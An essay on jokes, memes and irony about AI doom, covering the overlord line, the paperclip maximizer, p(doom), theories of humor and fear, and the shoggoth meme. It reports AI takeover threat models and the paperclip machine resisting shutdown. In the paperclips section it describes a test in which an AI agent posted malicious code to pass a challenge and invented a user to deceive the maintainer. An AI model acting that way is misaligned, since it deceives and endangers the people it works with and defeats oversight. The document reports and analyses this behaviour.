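# Gallows humor, memes and ironic detachment as responses to AI doom

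## The jokes, where they came from, and three claims about what they do

Gallows humor about artificial intelligence (AI) is joking about the prospect that advanced AI will kill humanity or permanently take away its power. This prospect is called AI doom, a label that doesn't imply any particular likelihood. Such jokes appear in headlines, comment threads, games and the small talk of AI researchers. Most are variations on a few stock jokes: welcoming the new robot overlords, imagining an AI that turns the world into paperclips, and asking someone for their odds of doom. Researchers have studied jokes about death, war and disease for decades, but few have tested jokes about AI catastrophe, so any claim about the effects of these jokes has to rely on research into those other subjects.

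### The warnings behind the jokes

People who warn of AI doom argue that companies are building systems that act on their own and may soon outdo people at most tasks, that nobody knows how to make such systems reliably want what people want, and that a capable enough system with the wrong goals could take control and keep it. In November 2026, Paul Christiano opened the second annual Hinton Lectures in Toronto by calling the risk of an AI takeover within three years high, and "something like a coin flip" if development goes on as fast as possible, as Wells reported in *Driverless* (2026). Christiano co-invented the method by which companies train chatbots on human ratings, and he had joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September. He said that after a takeover, AI systems would control Earth as humans do now, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen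 trying to stop the US military. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released in September, 73 percent of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Other experts dispute this picture. The day after Christiano's first lecture, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agreed that AI will transform society and keep improving quickly, but argued that the speed at which people and organizations change will set the pace of that transformation. They doubt that AI is close to automating AI research, which most forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend on, and cite a trial in which expert reviewers flatly rejected papers written by leading AI agents.

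### The overlord line

The best-known of the jokes comes from "Deep Space Homer", an episode of *The Simpsons* that Fox first broadcast on February 24, 1994. Homer Simpson breaks an ant farm aboard a space shuttle, and the newsreader Kent Brockman, seeing the ants on a live feed, takes them for giant insects about to conquer the Earth. He says on air: "I, for one, welcome our new insect overlords." He then reminds the ants that a trusted TV personality could help round up other people to work in their sugar caves. The joke is at Brockman's expense, because he surrenders unasked, in the formal language of a meeting, to an invasion that isn't happening.

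The sentence was easy to reuse. Linguists call a stock phrase with a slot to fill a "snowclone", and Ben Zimmer's *Could Watson parse a snowclone?* traces Language Log's interest in this one to 2004. Robots fit the slot naturally, and people have also filled it with chickens, an octopus and quadrotor drones. Know Your Meme's *I, For One, Welcome Our New Insect Overlords* records an image version that often features multinational corporations.

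Ken Jennings, who had once won 74 games in a row on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, attached the line to AI for good. In 2011 he and another champion, Brad Rutter, played against Watson, a question-answering computer built by IBM. Jennings got the last clue right (the answer was Bram Stoker) but could no longer catch the machine, and beside his answer he wrote, "I, for one, welcome our new computer overlords." *Computer Wins on 'Jeopardy!'* (Markoff, 2011) reports that Watson finished with $77,147 to his $24,000. The phrase was already circulating. The day before that episode aired, Salon's *"Jeopardy" confirms our darkest technology fears* (2011) opened with a quip about robot overlords enslaving the human race, then added that a dark fear of being beaten by our own creations always underlies such contests.

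Jennings changed the joke because he had just lost at trivia to a real opponent, whereas Brockman submits to a conqueror that doesn't exist. Markoff called Jennings's line a meek surrender, while Zimmer heard sarcasm, a borrowed line "wrapped in several layers of irony". The words fit both readings, which is largely why they are useful to anyone who wants to mention a fear without admitting to it.

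In the picture of AI behind the line, a new ruler with wants of its own takes power all at once and has some use for human helpers. Christiano's takeover shares the new ruler but leaves out the consolation of being useful to it. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the change or soon after, and nothing in his account suggests that flattery would help. Other critics also reject the idea of AI as a ruler. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor objected to treating AI as "akin to a separate species", whether one expects paradise from it or ruin. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argues that talk of autonomous entities escaping human control misdirects public concern. The public may be less misdirected than Sinha suggests. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 52 percent were more concerned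 about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent were more concerned about AI agents doing it by themselves, which is the only one of the two fears that a joke about overlords covers.

### Paperclips

The paperclip joke comes from a 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a machine that is far more intelligent than any human and whose top goal is to make paperclips. It starts with wire and a factory, then acquires more factories to make more paperclips. It stops people from switching it off, because that would mean fewer paperclips. When iron runs short, it uses the atoms in everything else, including people, and after the Earth it moves on to the rest of space. The machine never hates anyone or disobeys. Philosophers and programmers now call it the paperclip maximizer.

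The paperclip story is funny because it pairs the dullest object in the office with the end of the world, and because the machine does precisely what somebody asked for. The silliness is necessary to Bostrom's argument, because if a goal this pointless can be combined with enormous intelligence, then intelligence by itself doesn't guarantee good sense about what to want. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who hosts the Toronto lectures, making the same point, that being intelligent and wanting what we want are "two very different things". The story also depends on the ideas that almost any goal gives a machine reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, and that this machine pursues its goal without limit, so no number of paperclips is enough.

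That last idea is the easiest to doubt, because nobody trains today's AI systems on a single fixed goal of this kind. Christiano's more ordinary complaint is that training rewards a system for scoring well, and the system can learn to do so in ways its makers never wanted. The example he gave in Toronto came from a test by the UK AI Security Institute. By Field's account, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to meet a challenge it had been set, then invented a user to persuade the human who maintained the code that all was well. Only a test result was at stake, but the agent treated a person as an obstacle to its task, as the AI in the paperclip story does.

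In October 2017 the game designer Frank Lantz turned the thought experiment into *Universal Paperclips*, a free browser game in which the player is the AI. The player starts by clicking a button to make paperclips one at a time, setting prices and buying wire, until machines take over the clicking. The player wins human trust with gifts such as cures for cancer and male baldness, then uses the resulting freedom to release a fleet of hypnotic drones. After that, people no longer appear in the game's figures, and the player converts first the Earth and then the universe into paperclips. The display stays as plain as a spreadsheet throughout. The game has players act out what Bostrom asks readers to believe a reasonable agent could do, and they usually continue for hours because the next upgrade is always close. Most players presumably know where the game is heading, but they keep playing.

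### p(doom)

In probability textbooks, P(A) means the probability of an event A. Members of online forums about AI risk, half joking, replaced A with "doom", and p(doom) came to mean a person's own probability that AI leads to human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The humor comes from using homework notation to ask whether everyone will die, asking as casually as if the question were about someone's star sign, and accepting "about 20 percent" as an answer.

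It rests on the view that a single number can usefully sum up what a person believes about an event that has never happened. There are no past takeovers to count, so the number is a degree of belief and can't be checked the way a rate of car accidents can. It also depends on the exact question. Press reports of Christiano's Toronto appearances contain at least three figures. The coin flip applies to a takeover within three years if companies build AI as fast as they can. The figure in the headline of Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026) is for a takeover next year. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, quotes him giving "maybe 20 percent" to the chance that within a year AI going wrong will have stopped people from living normally, whether through death, enslavement or collateral damage. These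 figures don't contradict each other, but people who swap p(doom) figures at parties rarely say which event they mean, by what date, or how fast they assume the companies will go.

### Kinds of joke

Several terms for this sort of humor overlap, and studies don't always distinguish them. Gallows humor is joking about a death or disaster by people who are, or feel, threatened by it. For example, in a Slate essay after his defeat, Jennings called himself and Rutter the first knowledge workers to lose their jobs to the new machines, and said the story had a happy ending, at least until the system became sentient and worked out the nuclear launch codes. The same remark from an IBM salesman would not be gallows humor, because the machines weren't threatening the salesman's job.

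A meme is an image, phrase or video format that many people copy and alter online. Examples include the overlord line and the shoggoth, a tentacled monster in a smiley-face mask that AI researchers use to represent a chatbot. The word "meme" describes how something spreads, so a meme can also be gallows humor, or not be funny at all.

Satire criticizes a target. Wilkins satirized Christiano for warning of catastrophe while sitting on the board of a company that builds AI, and asked readers to imagine Miles Dyson, the engineer in *Terminator 2*, learning that his work will wipe out humanity and still going to the office. People can laugh at that whether they think the danger is real or nonsense. Parody imitates and exaggerates a familiar genre or work, and needn't criticize anything. *Universal Paperclips* parodies "clicker" games, in which players tap a button to make a number go up.

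Ironic detachment is harder to define, because it is a way of speaking more than a form of joke. The speaker discusses a serious matter without making clear whether they mean what they say, and so avoids committing to a position. In January 2013 a user identified only as S.S. posted *All Hail Our Robot Overlords!* (2013) on the White House's public petition site. The petition was filed under civil rights and technology. Its whole text was "So that is it", and it made no request of the government. S.S. might have been mocking people who fear robots, mocking petitions, or expressing a little dread, and could have denied any of these.

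### What studies measure

Whether a joke "works" depends on which result is meant, and researchers measure at least five. Mirth is how amused a person reports being by the joke, usually on a rating scale. Worry is how anxious the person feels about the danger. Perceived risk is how likely and how serious the person thinks the danger is. Intention is what people say they will do, such as write to a politician, and behavior is what they then do.

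Amusement, worry, risk estimates, intentions and actions can change independently. Someone may laugh hard at a paperclip cartoon and feel calmer, but still put the risk at one in five and never do the further reading they promised to do. Polls don't always separate these responses either. When Quinnipiac University interviewers asked people how concerned they were about human survival, "very" could mean that someone loses sleep over AI or only that they judge the danger serious. Results on amusement are the least informative about AI doom, since people can find a joke very funny without changing how they feel about the risk, what they believe or what they do.

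### Three claims

People who defend or criticize jokes about AI doom usually have one of three effects in mind.

The kindest view is that joking helps people bear the threat. Jennings came close to saying this in The Outline's interview *Ken Jennings wants you to buy a duck*. As a student he had watched the chess champion Garry Kasparov lose to IBM's Deep Blue and rant that the computer had cheated, and he concluded, "If you lose to the computer, have some fun with it." His own loss was still painful, and he said in the same interview that being the man who knows things was much of his identity and that it felt obsolete after Watson. If joking helps in this way, people who joke should worry less or find the worry easier to live with, while still seeing about as much risk and being at least as able to act as before.

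On a harsher view, joking lets people avoid the threat. They feel better because they have stopped treating it as real, or as their concern. Worry falls in this case too, so a study that measures only worry can't distinguish relief from avoidance. Researchers would also have to check whether perceived risk, intention or behavior fell. One route to avoidance is message discounting, in which the audience dismisses a warning as "just a joke". People who tell the jokes can use the same excuse, and Jennings told The Outline that he favors giving less of a free pass to those who say they were only joking.

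Some also hope that joking spreads the warning. Jennings, in the same conversation, called jokes a "uniquely persuasive and contagious way for ideas to spread". Jokes certainly are contagious, but they spread a warning only if they reach people who don't already worry, and those people find the danger in the joke and believe some part of it. A listener could reconstruct the argument in the paperclip story, but the overlord line contains hardly any argument. Warnings also get distorted as they spread. In the article with the Dyson joke, Wilkins changed the timeframe for Christiano's coin flip from three years to "the next year or so".

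Opinion polls can't show whether jokes have helped spread the warning. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share among conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. Many other events in those years could have caused the rise. If memes caused it, they affected almost only liberals, which is possible but would need explaining.

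All three claims can be true at once. A researcher who has thought about the danger for ten years may joke to get through the week, a colleague may joke to avoid thinking about it, and a teenager may first hear of it from a meme that either of them made. A joke's effect could depend as much on timing as on temperament. By Sinha's count, alarm about AI safety has taken over public debate at least once a year since 2023, and a joke that told people something new in the first wave may be easy to ignore by the fourth. The same person can also use the same joke for relief on a bad evening and as an excuse not to sign a petition on another day.

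The claims contradict each other when they concern the same person, joke and result, since a meme can't both raise and lower one reader's perceived risk at once. It can do both across a group of readers, which can hide its effects in an experiment. Suppose half the people who see a joke raise their estimate of the danger by one point and the other half lower theirs by one point. The average change is zero, so a study that reports only the average will find no effect.

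## Theories of what joking does to fear

An average can hide opposite reactions, so anyone testing jokes about AI doom needs some idea beforehand of who will react which way. Theories of humor are an obvious source, but most of their creators wanted to explain why people laugh and wrote little about fear. Theories of persuasion fill part of that gap. The overlord line is a good test of all these theories because Kent Brockman and Ken Jennings used it in such different situations.

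### Freud's condemned man

Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, built his account of humor around a criminal who is led to the gallows on a Monday and remarks, "Well, the week's beginning nicely." In *Humour* (1927), Freud first explains the listener's pleasure. A listener who sees someone in a terrible position expects him to show anger, fear or despair, and gets ready to feel some of it too. When the man jokes instead, the listener has no use for the emotion he prepared, and the effort he saves turns into pleasure.

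Freud found it harder to explain how a joke affects the person who makes it. He divided the mind into an ego, which has a person's everyday wants and fears, and a super-ego, an inner authority that inherits the role of the parents and is usually strict. He proposed that people who joke about their own danger shift the emotional weight from the ego to the super-ego. To the super-ego, the ego looks tiny and its troubles trivial, as a child's troubles look to an adult, so the fear weakens.

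Freud distinguished humor from resignation. The condemned man could have said that his death hardly mattered, since the world wouldn't end because of it. Freud found that speech wise and true but humorless, because the speaker accepts the facts, while a humorist refuses to let them hurt. People who fear AI doom can't use the same reasoning, because they fear that the world will end.

Jennings's version of the overlord line fits this account closely. Viewers had watched a champion lose and were ready to feel sorry for him, but he quoted a cartoon instead. If Freud is right, the line should work best when the audience expects the speaker to be upset. It should do little for listeners who think AI is harmless, because they have no fear to relieve. The joke should reduce the teller's worry and, to a lesser degree, the audience's, since Freud took the listener's pleasure to be an echo of the teller's.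 He expected this sort of humor to produce a smile at most, and he thought many people couldn't enjoy it at all.

Freud left open whether joking makes the danger itself look smaller. He wrote that the super-ego in humor is "repudiating reality and serving an illusion", and he grouped humor with neurosis, madness and intoxication as ways to evade suffering. He thought humor differed from the others because people can use it and stay sane. His example was a man minutes from the gallows, who had nothing left to do that an illusion could prevent. An illusion might do more harm to people who joke about AI doom, because they can still vote, change jobs or write to a politician.

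### Tension, superiority and surprise

Freud's essay belongs to the relief theories, which treat laughter as a release or saving of nervous energy. The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer had a simple version, in which built-up excitement that turns out to have no use escapes through the muscles. Dureuil, Sportouch and Laimou (2026) explain in *Humour in the Nazi camps* that Freud's 1905 book on jokes had a more elaborate version, in which a joke saves the effort of holding back a forbidden thought and humor spares people a painful feeling. The overlord line could do either, since some people who are afraid of AI would also be embarrassed to admit it. Either way, the tension has to be there before the joke, so the line should get a bigger laugh just after an alarming news story than on a quiet day, and the relief should last only until the next story.

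Superiority theorists think people laugh because they suddenly feel better than somebody else. Thomas Hobbes called the feeling "sudden glory", and it can be ugly. Dureuil and colleagues cite research on the Soviet labor camps, where criminals joked about weaker prisoners' misfortunes to show their own superiority. The overlord line's effect on fear depends on whom the listener looks down on. *Simpsons* viewers look down on Brockman for collaborating, and they can do so while still thinking that an invasion would be dreadful. Other listeners hear the line as mockery of people who are scared of robots. They feel superior to the worriers, so they would look foolish if they admitted to the same fear soon afterward.

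Incongruity theories, which go back to Kant and Schopenhauer, explain laughter by a mismatch between what people expect and what they get. Brockman's formality in the face of an invasion is such a mismatch. This is probably the best explanation of why the line is funny, but it doesn't involve fear. It predicts that the line becomes less funny with each repetition, because someone who has read it under many robot videos knows what is coming. If the line gets fewer laughs now than it did in 2011, boredom could explain the change as well as dread could.

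### Benign violations

Peter McGraw and Caleb Warren added a condition about safety in *Benign Violations* (2010), arguing that people laugh when they see something as wrong or threatening and acceptable at the same time. McGraw's shorthand, in Gizmodo's *Why Do We Use Dark Humor to Deal With Terrifying Situations?*, is "wrong yet okay". A violation can seem benign because another norm permits it, because the listener doesn't care much about the norm it breaks, or because it is distant, meaning long ago, far away or probably not real. Brockman's treason is easy to see as benign because he is a cartoon character, his conquerors are ants, and few viewers care much whether newsreaders are loyal.

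Distance should help a joke only up to a point, because a threat that is remote enough stops seeming like a threat. McGraw, Warren and Lawrence Williams tested this in *The Rise and Fall of Humor* (2014), using tweets from a joke account that posted in the voice of Hurricane Sandy. They asked about a thousand people online to rate how funny the tweets were, in waves from just before the storm hit the US coast in October 2012 until about 100 days later. Ratings dropped as the damage became clear, reached their lowest point about two weeks after landfall, peaked at about five weeks, then fell again. The late fall is the most useful result because the old formula that comedy is tragedy plus time doesn't predict it. However, the study covers only one storm, and the researchers couldn't control what else their raters read.

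Unlike a hurricane, AI doom has no set date of arrival, so how distant it seems depends on what each person believes. Someone who thinks a takeover is impossible sees no violation in the overlord line, only a silly sentence. Someone who accepts Christiano's 50/50 odds may find it too close to laugh at. The theory predicts that people between those positions will laugh most. It also predicts that visible progress in AI will make the line funnier for people who had thought the idea remote and less funny for people who already took it seriously.

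A laugh, then, is a sign that somebody feels fairly safe, but it doesn't show that the joke made them feel that way. McGraw distinguishes a "thermostat approach", in which people joke in order to cope, from a "thermometer approach", in which they joke to show that they have already coped. The psychologist Adrienne Wood, also writing for Gizmodo, leans toward the thermometer. She regards humor as a form of play, notes that humans and other animals play only when they feel safe, and advises people to save dark jokes for moments when the threat isn't imminent. A researcher who finds that people who joke about AI are calmer than others can't tell which explanation is right without having measured their worry before the joke. Measuring worry beforehand also guards against a weakness in benign violation theory, which is that anyone can decide after the laugh that the violation must have been benign.

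In *Horror and Humor* (1999), the philosopher Noël Carroll observed that horror and comedy use much the same creatures. A monster is dangerous, and it also breaks the categories people use to sort the world, for example by being both dead and alive, or part human and part animal. Without the danger, it still breaks those categories, which makes it material for comedy. This is how Frankenstein's monster could terrify audiences in 1931 and appear in a comedy with Abbott and Costello in 1948.

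A machine that talks and plans also breaks a category, because people expect to find minds in living bodies. A Serbian study has since applied Carroll's account to AI. *The Simpsons* removes the danger because viewers know that the ants are only ants, and Watson was harmless because all it could do was answer quiz questions. On Carroll's account, the line should work for machines like that and begin to fail when the machine can do damage. It would sound different as a comment on the agent that posted malicious code and invented a user to cover for it. But Carroll was writing about fiction, and a story can make its monster harmless without changing anything outside the story. Viewers might laugh at the ants and still think AI is as dangerous as before, unless they carried the harmless picture over to real systems.

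### Jokes as resistance

Antonin Obrdlik, a Czech sociologist, asked what gallows humor does for a whole population, whereas the theories so far concern one person and one joke. His 1942 article drew on jokes told in the Czech lands under German occupation. According to Davies's summary in *Humour and Protest* (2007), Obrdlik took the number of jokes as proof of a vigorous resistance movement, and believed that they kept up its morale while wearing down the enemy's. People who hear such a joke learn that someone else hates the occupiers too, so they feel less alone and less afraid. Obrdlik also watched how the occupiers reacted, and argued that rulers reveal their doubts when they retaliate against jokes, since confident rulers can ignore them.

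Later scholars have accepted parts of this account. In *Funny as hell*, Üngör and Verkerke (2015) compared the humor of victims of Nazi repression, the war in Bosnia and the violence in Syria, and concluded that it helped people cope, held groups together and let them criticize the perpetrators. The claim about resistance has less support. Davies cites the historian Chad Bryant, who showed that the Czech resistance was negligible in size and achieved nothing. People regularly reported the jokes to the Czech government in exile as a measure of resistance, and had little else to report. Davies adds that after the war, many people in occupied Europe cited the jokes they had told as proof that they had resisted, although most had more or less collaborated.

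Davies concluded that political jokes are "a thermometer not a thermostat". McGraw uses the same image, but Davies applies it to a whole society, which he thinks jokes are extremely unlikely to change much, even taken together. His main evidence comes from the Soviet Union and its satellites. If people joked more as repression got worse, Stalin's terror should have produced the most jokes. Far more seem to date from the milder decades after 1956, when joking had become safer, with a peak around the start of the 1980s. Davies also thinks communist rule produced so many jokes because it interfered in so much of life, from science to shopping, and gave people more to joke about than Franco's dictatorship in Spain did.

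Waterlow, in *More than Resistance*, takes a position between Obrdlik's and Davies's. He read the criminal records of several hundred Soviet citizens sentenced in the 1930s for telling jokes, most often to ten years in the camps. Few seem to have considered themselves opponents of the regime. One man, served bad tinned fish in his works canteen, repeated Stalin's slogan that life had become better and merrier. Waterlow argues that such jokes briefly gave people a sense of control and assured them that they were not fools, while also helping them accept bad conditions and go on working.

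Obrdlik's theory is hard to apply to the overlord line, because an AI has no morale to wear down. The companies that build it do, and could in principle find the joke embarrassing, but the line mocks a collaborator rather than the conqueror. The theory's account of how jokes affect the people who share them still applies. If Obrdlik was right about that effect, people who trade overlord jokes should feel less alone with their worry and be readier to act together. If Waterlow is right, they should feel better but not act any differently. Davies's argument about the breadth of communist rule suggests that jokes about AI will multiply as AI enters more of daily life, whether or not anyone becomes more afraid of it.

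### Whether the warning gets through

None of this explains much about listeners who haven't made up their minds. Persuasion researchers have two rival ideas about what a joke does to the argument inside it, and Droog and Burgers (2024) define both in *The underlying mechanisms of the persuasiveness of different types of satirical news*. Message discounting is the "just a joke" response, which lowers people's motivation to examine the message. Resource allocation lowers their ability to examine it, because getting the joke takes so much effort that they have little attention left for arguing back.

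The two explanations are easy to confuse because both predict fewer counterarguments, and some researchers expect more agreement to follow in either case. But a listener who is too busy working out the joke to object may absorb its point, while one who discounts the joke has no reason to object to it or believe it. In Droog and Burgers's experiments, discounting went with less agreement. Robin Nabi and colleagues, who developed the discounting idea in 2007, suspected that the loss of persuasion might be temporary, because people may remember the point of a joke after they have forgotten that the speaker was joking. Psychologists call this a sleeper effect.

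To tell the two apart, Droog and Burgers ask people how far they agree with statements such as "The host was just joking", and separately how hard they found it to think about the message. They also expect audiences to discount an exaggeration, because it is playful and easy to follow, but to work harder at a comparison between two unlike things, which can carry an argument.

The overlord line is closer to an exaggeration. Anyone who knows it understands it without effort, so resource allocation can't add much to its effect. Discounting can reduce that effect, since the line is famous as a joke. The paperclip story should be more effective, because readers have to follow Bostrom's argument to get the joke.

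Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, published in 1992, describes how people respond to warnings. They first judge how bad the threat is and how likely it is to reach them, and ignore the warning if the threat seems minor or unlikely. If it looks serious, they become afraid and consider whether any response would work and whether they could carry it out. Those who think they can respond effectively try to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated, while the rest try to control their fear by denying the threat, avoiding the subject or attacking whoever raised it.

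Witte's model explains how one joke could affect people differently. Brockman's overlord line recommends only surrender, so it suggests no useful response to AI. The model predicts that frightened listeners who see nothing they can do will use the joke to control their fear, and that their perceived risk will fall along with their worry. This resembles what the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton called psychic numbing in people who lived with nuclear weapons. Listeners who do have a plan can laugh and still follow it. Not all of the model has held up. A 2015 review of more than a hundred papers on frightening messages, by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, found that such messages work better when they include advice, but found no circumstances in which they backfire.

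### Irony as a habit

The novelist David Foster Wallace argued that habitual irony does harm, even if a single joke may not, in "E Unibus Pluram", a 1993 essay about television and American fiction. An earlier generation of writers, he wrote, had used irony to expose the gap between what institutions said and what they did, and then television adopted it. In one of his examples, a series of commercials, a salesman called Joe Isuzu told outrageous lies about the cars, and viewers could congratulate themselves on seeing through advertising while they watched an advertisement. Wallace thought irony was good at tearing down hypocrisy but gave people nothing to put in its place, and that anyone who asked an ironist what he really meant came across as a prig.

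That last point applies to the overlord line. The natural reply to "I, for one, welcome our new robot overlords" is to ask whether the speaker thinks it will happen, but hardly anyone asks, because the question spoils the joke. If Wallace is right, people who joke this way for years should find it harder to state any view about AI. A company that makes the joke about its own product gets the same benefit as the carmaker, since its critics have nothing left to expose.

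The German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk described a colder version of this habit in *Critique of Cynical Reason* (1983). His modern cynic knows that his actions conflict with his beliefs, but carries on because he has to earn a living and someone else would do the job if he didn't. Sloterdijk called this "enlightened false consciousness". It differs from message discounting because the cynic has weighed the warning and accepts it. In a survey, he would report high perceived risk and low intention to act, and more information wouldn't make him act.

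Defenders of irony reply that it lets people raise subjects they couldn't discuss directly. Dureuil and colleagues recount that in 1943 prisoners at Dachau staged a comedy about a murderous Count Adolar, a barely disguised parody of Hitler, and that it ran for a few weeks before the authorities banned it. An inmate of Drancy, the transit camp near Paris, wrote home about a very good holiday at "Drancy beach". Sloterdijk himself admired the older, ruder mockery of the Greek philosopher Diogenes, who insulted the powerful to their faces. Nobody censors talk of AI doom, but people fear sounding like cranks. Someone who makes the overlord joke at dinner can find out whether anyone else is worried, without embarrassment if nobody is.

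Jokes told under communism offer some evidence about whether joking keeps people from acting later. Some scholars thought that late Soviet joke-tellers, much like Sloterdijk's cynics, could no longer imagine an alternative. Davies doubts this because communist rule collapsed so quickly in 1989, once it was clear that Soviet troops wouldn't intervene. He argues that jokers switched to open opposition as soon as they had the chance, so decades of irony evidently hadn't left them unable to act. But he is reasoning about whole countries and can't show that the people who told the most jokes were among those who marched.

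### Where the theories predict opposite results

The sharpest disagreement is about what happens as the danger comes closer. Relief theorists should expect more laughter, because there is more tension to release, while McGraw and Warren should expect the most worried people to stop laughing. Davies's count of Soviet jokes seems to favor McGraw and Warren, but under Stalin a joke could send its teller to a labor camp, so people may have kept quiet to avoid punishment. Jokes about AI overlords don't carry that risk, so counting how often people make them before and after an alarming event would be a cleaner test.

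In Freud's theory, humor spares people an emotion they would otherwise feel, so those with some fear of AI should enjoy a joke about AI doom most. Superiority theory implies that people without that fear should enjoy it most, if the butt of the joke is the person who fears robots. An experimenter could settle this fairly easily by asking people to estimate the risk before showing them the joke.

If worry falls after a joke, the theories differ on what happens to perceived risk. Waterlow's joke-tellers felt better but still saw exactly what was wrong, which suggests that perceived risk would stay the same. In Witte's theory, both worry and perceived risk should fall among frightened listeners who can do nothing about the threat. Under resource allocation, perceived risk could even rise if the joke contains a claim and is hard enough to follow. That theory therefore favors difficult jokes,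 whereas anyone concerned about the message being discounted would want the audience to see quickly that the speaker is serious.

Witte's and Sloterdijk's theories predict different responses when people are given something useful to do. In Witte's model, frightened people who learn of a step that might work, and feel able to take it, no longer need the joke to control their fear and should take the step. Sloterdijk's cynic would agree that the step was a good idea, but would joke about it and go back to work without taking it.

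## Jokes among AI researchers and people who expect catastrophe

Sloterdijk's cynic has counterparts in the AI industry, where some people who build the systems also think they may be dangerous. Early in 2023 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, noticed a sticker on an AI executive's laptop in San Francisco. It showed an octopus-like creature with many eyes and a yellow smiley face on one tentacle. The executive calls it "the most important meme in A.I." in Roose's article, which is excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *What is the Shoggoth?* (2023). We can't tell from the sticker whether its owner was frightened, resigned or just liked the image, and most jokes by insiders are similarly ambiguous. There is more evidence about an essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, published on April Fools' Day 2022, because many readers wrote down how they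 had taken it.

### The shoggoth and its mask

The creature on the laptop is a shoggoth. In H. P. Lovecraft's 1936 novella *At the Mountains of Madness*, shoggoths are shapeless masses that change form to suit a task. An ancient alien race creates them as slaves, and they eventually revolt. Goujon and Ricci, in *Shoggoth with Smiley Face* (2024), trace the link with AI to 2015, when an eerie computer-generated picture from Google leaked onto Reddit and someone asked whether the machine had created a shoggoth. At that point the joke was only about how the picture looked.

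The chatbot version dates from December 30, 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A Twitter user had written that humans couldn't accept the truth about GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, and that they had modified it to make it understandable. Another user, @TetraspaceWest, replied with a crude drawing of two shoggoths, one captioned "GPT-3" and the other, with a small smiley-face mask, captioned "GPT-3 + RLHF". RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that Christiano helped invent.

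To get the joke, a reader has to know roughly how companies make a chatbot. They first train a model to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. The result can continue a recipe or a racist rant equally well, and has no settled manner. Next they train it on a smaller set of examples so that it answers like a partner in conversation. Finally, people rate its answers, and further training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. In a more elaborate drawing from February 2023, by the user @anthrupad, arrows link the first stage to a gaping opening in the monster, the second to a pink human face and the third to a little smiling ball. The ball is small compared with the monster because human feedback changes the part that users meet, while most of what the model absorbed from the text stays underneath, where nobody understands it well.

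People disagree about how threatening the shoggoth is supposed to be, so a person who laughs at the drawing could have any of several ideas in mind. @TetraspaceWest told Roose that it stood for something that thinks in a way humans don't understand, and wasn't necessarily evil or sentient. O'Toole (2024), in *Meme in AI*, describes the creature as indifferent to what humans need and says the mask lets it pretend to care. Farrell and Shalizi (2023), in *Behold the AI shoggoth*, point to Lovecraft's plot, in which the servants rebel. They think the meme spread because many Silicon Valley rationalists (members of an online community devoted to clear reasoning) fear that AI will displace or destroy humanity.

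The shoggoth meme spread slowly at first. The original tweet got a little over 600 likes in its first two months, according to Know Your Meme's *shoggoth with smiley face artificial intelligence*. In February 2023 Elon Musk posted a version that got about 72,000 likes before he deleted it, according to Lambert, who teaches a course on RLHF. The same month, a test version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot told Roose that it wanted to be free and alive, and a friend in the industry congratulated him on "glimpsing the shoggoth", as if the disturbing conversation had been a sort of initiation. In March Helen Toner, a policy researcher who joined OpenAI's board, used @anthrupad's picture to explain the stages of training in a thread that drew nearly 700,000 views. By the end of June the New York Times, CNBC, Newsweek and The Economist had all run articles about shoggoths.

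Goujon and Ricci collected 1,271 relevant posts and 630 images from X (formerly Twitter), covering the ten years to January 2024. Posting rose steeply from February 2023 and then tailed off, with a brief revival after Roose's article. They describe two uses of the joke. People display it on stickers, mugs and soft toys to show that they belong among those who follow AI closely, and they také use it to teach, as in Toner's thread. The researchers think each use helped the other, because outsiders who saw the joke displayed asked what it meant. That is plausible, but their collection includes only people who posted about shoggoths on one platform, so it can't show what share of AI researchers make the joke or what Toner's readers believed afterward.

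### Whether the shoggoth informs or misleads

The shoggoth drawing is a fair summary of how companies train chatbots. It is less accurate about what is inside one, because a mask suggests a single hidden being with its own intentions. One forum user proposed "a pile of masks" instead, with no true self underneath. Another replied that a shoggoth might well be a pile of masks, since the whole idea is that nobody can tell.

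Researchers at AI companies now seriously discuss whether there is anything behind the character a chatbot plays. In *The persona selection model*, from February 2026, Anthropic proposes that the last stages of training refine one character, the Assistant, and that users mostly interact with this character. The paper describes a range of views on what else there might be. At one end is the masked shoggoth, a model that has its own agenda and only plays the Assistant. At the other end, the model is like a neutral operating system running a simulation in which the Assistant lives. The shoggoth meme therefore presents one side of an open dispute as settled fact.

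Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, keep the shoggoth comparison but drop the idea of rebellion. In *Shoggoths amongst us*, Farrell (2023) argues that modern life already depends on systems that condense more knowledge than any person could hold. A car-battery maker needn't know how lithium is mined, only what it costs, because the price sums up the rest. Bureaucracies reduce messy local situations to categories, and opinion polls reduce millions of views to "the public". These systems can look friendly until someone loses a job to one or is put in the wrong category. A language model condenses the written record in much the same way, so Farrell considers it a baby shoggoth beside much bigger ones. In his view, the mask hides only what people have said and written. Shalizi's note *On Shoggothim* (2023) adds the psychologist Alison Gopnik's view that such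 a model is more like a library catalog than a mind.

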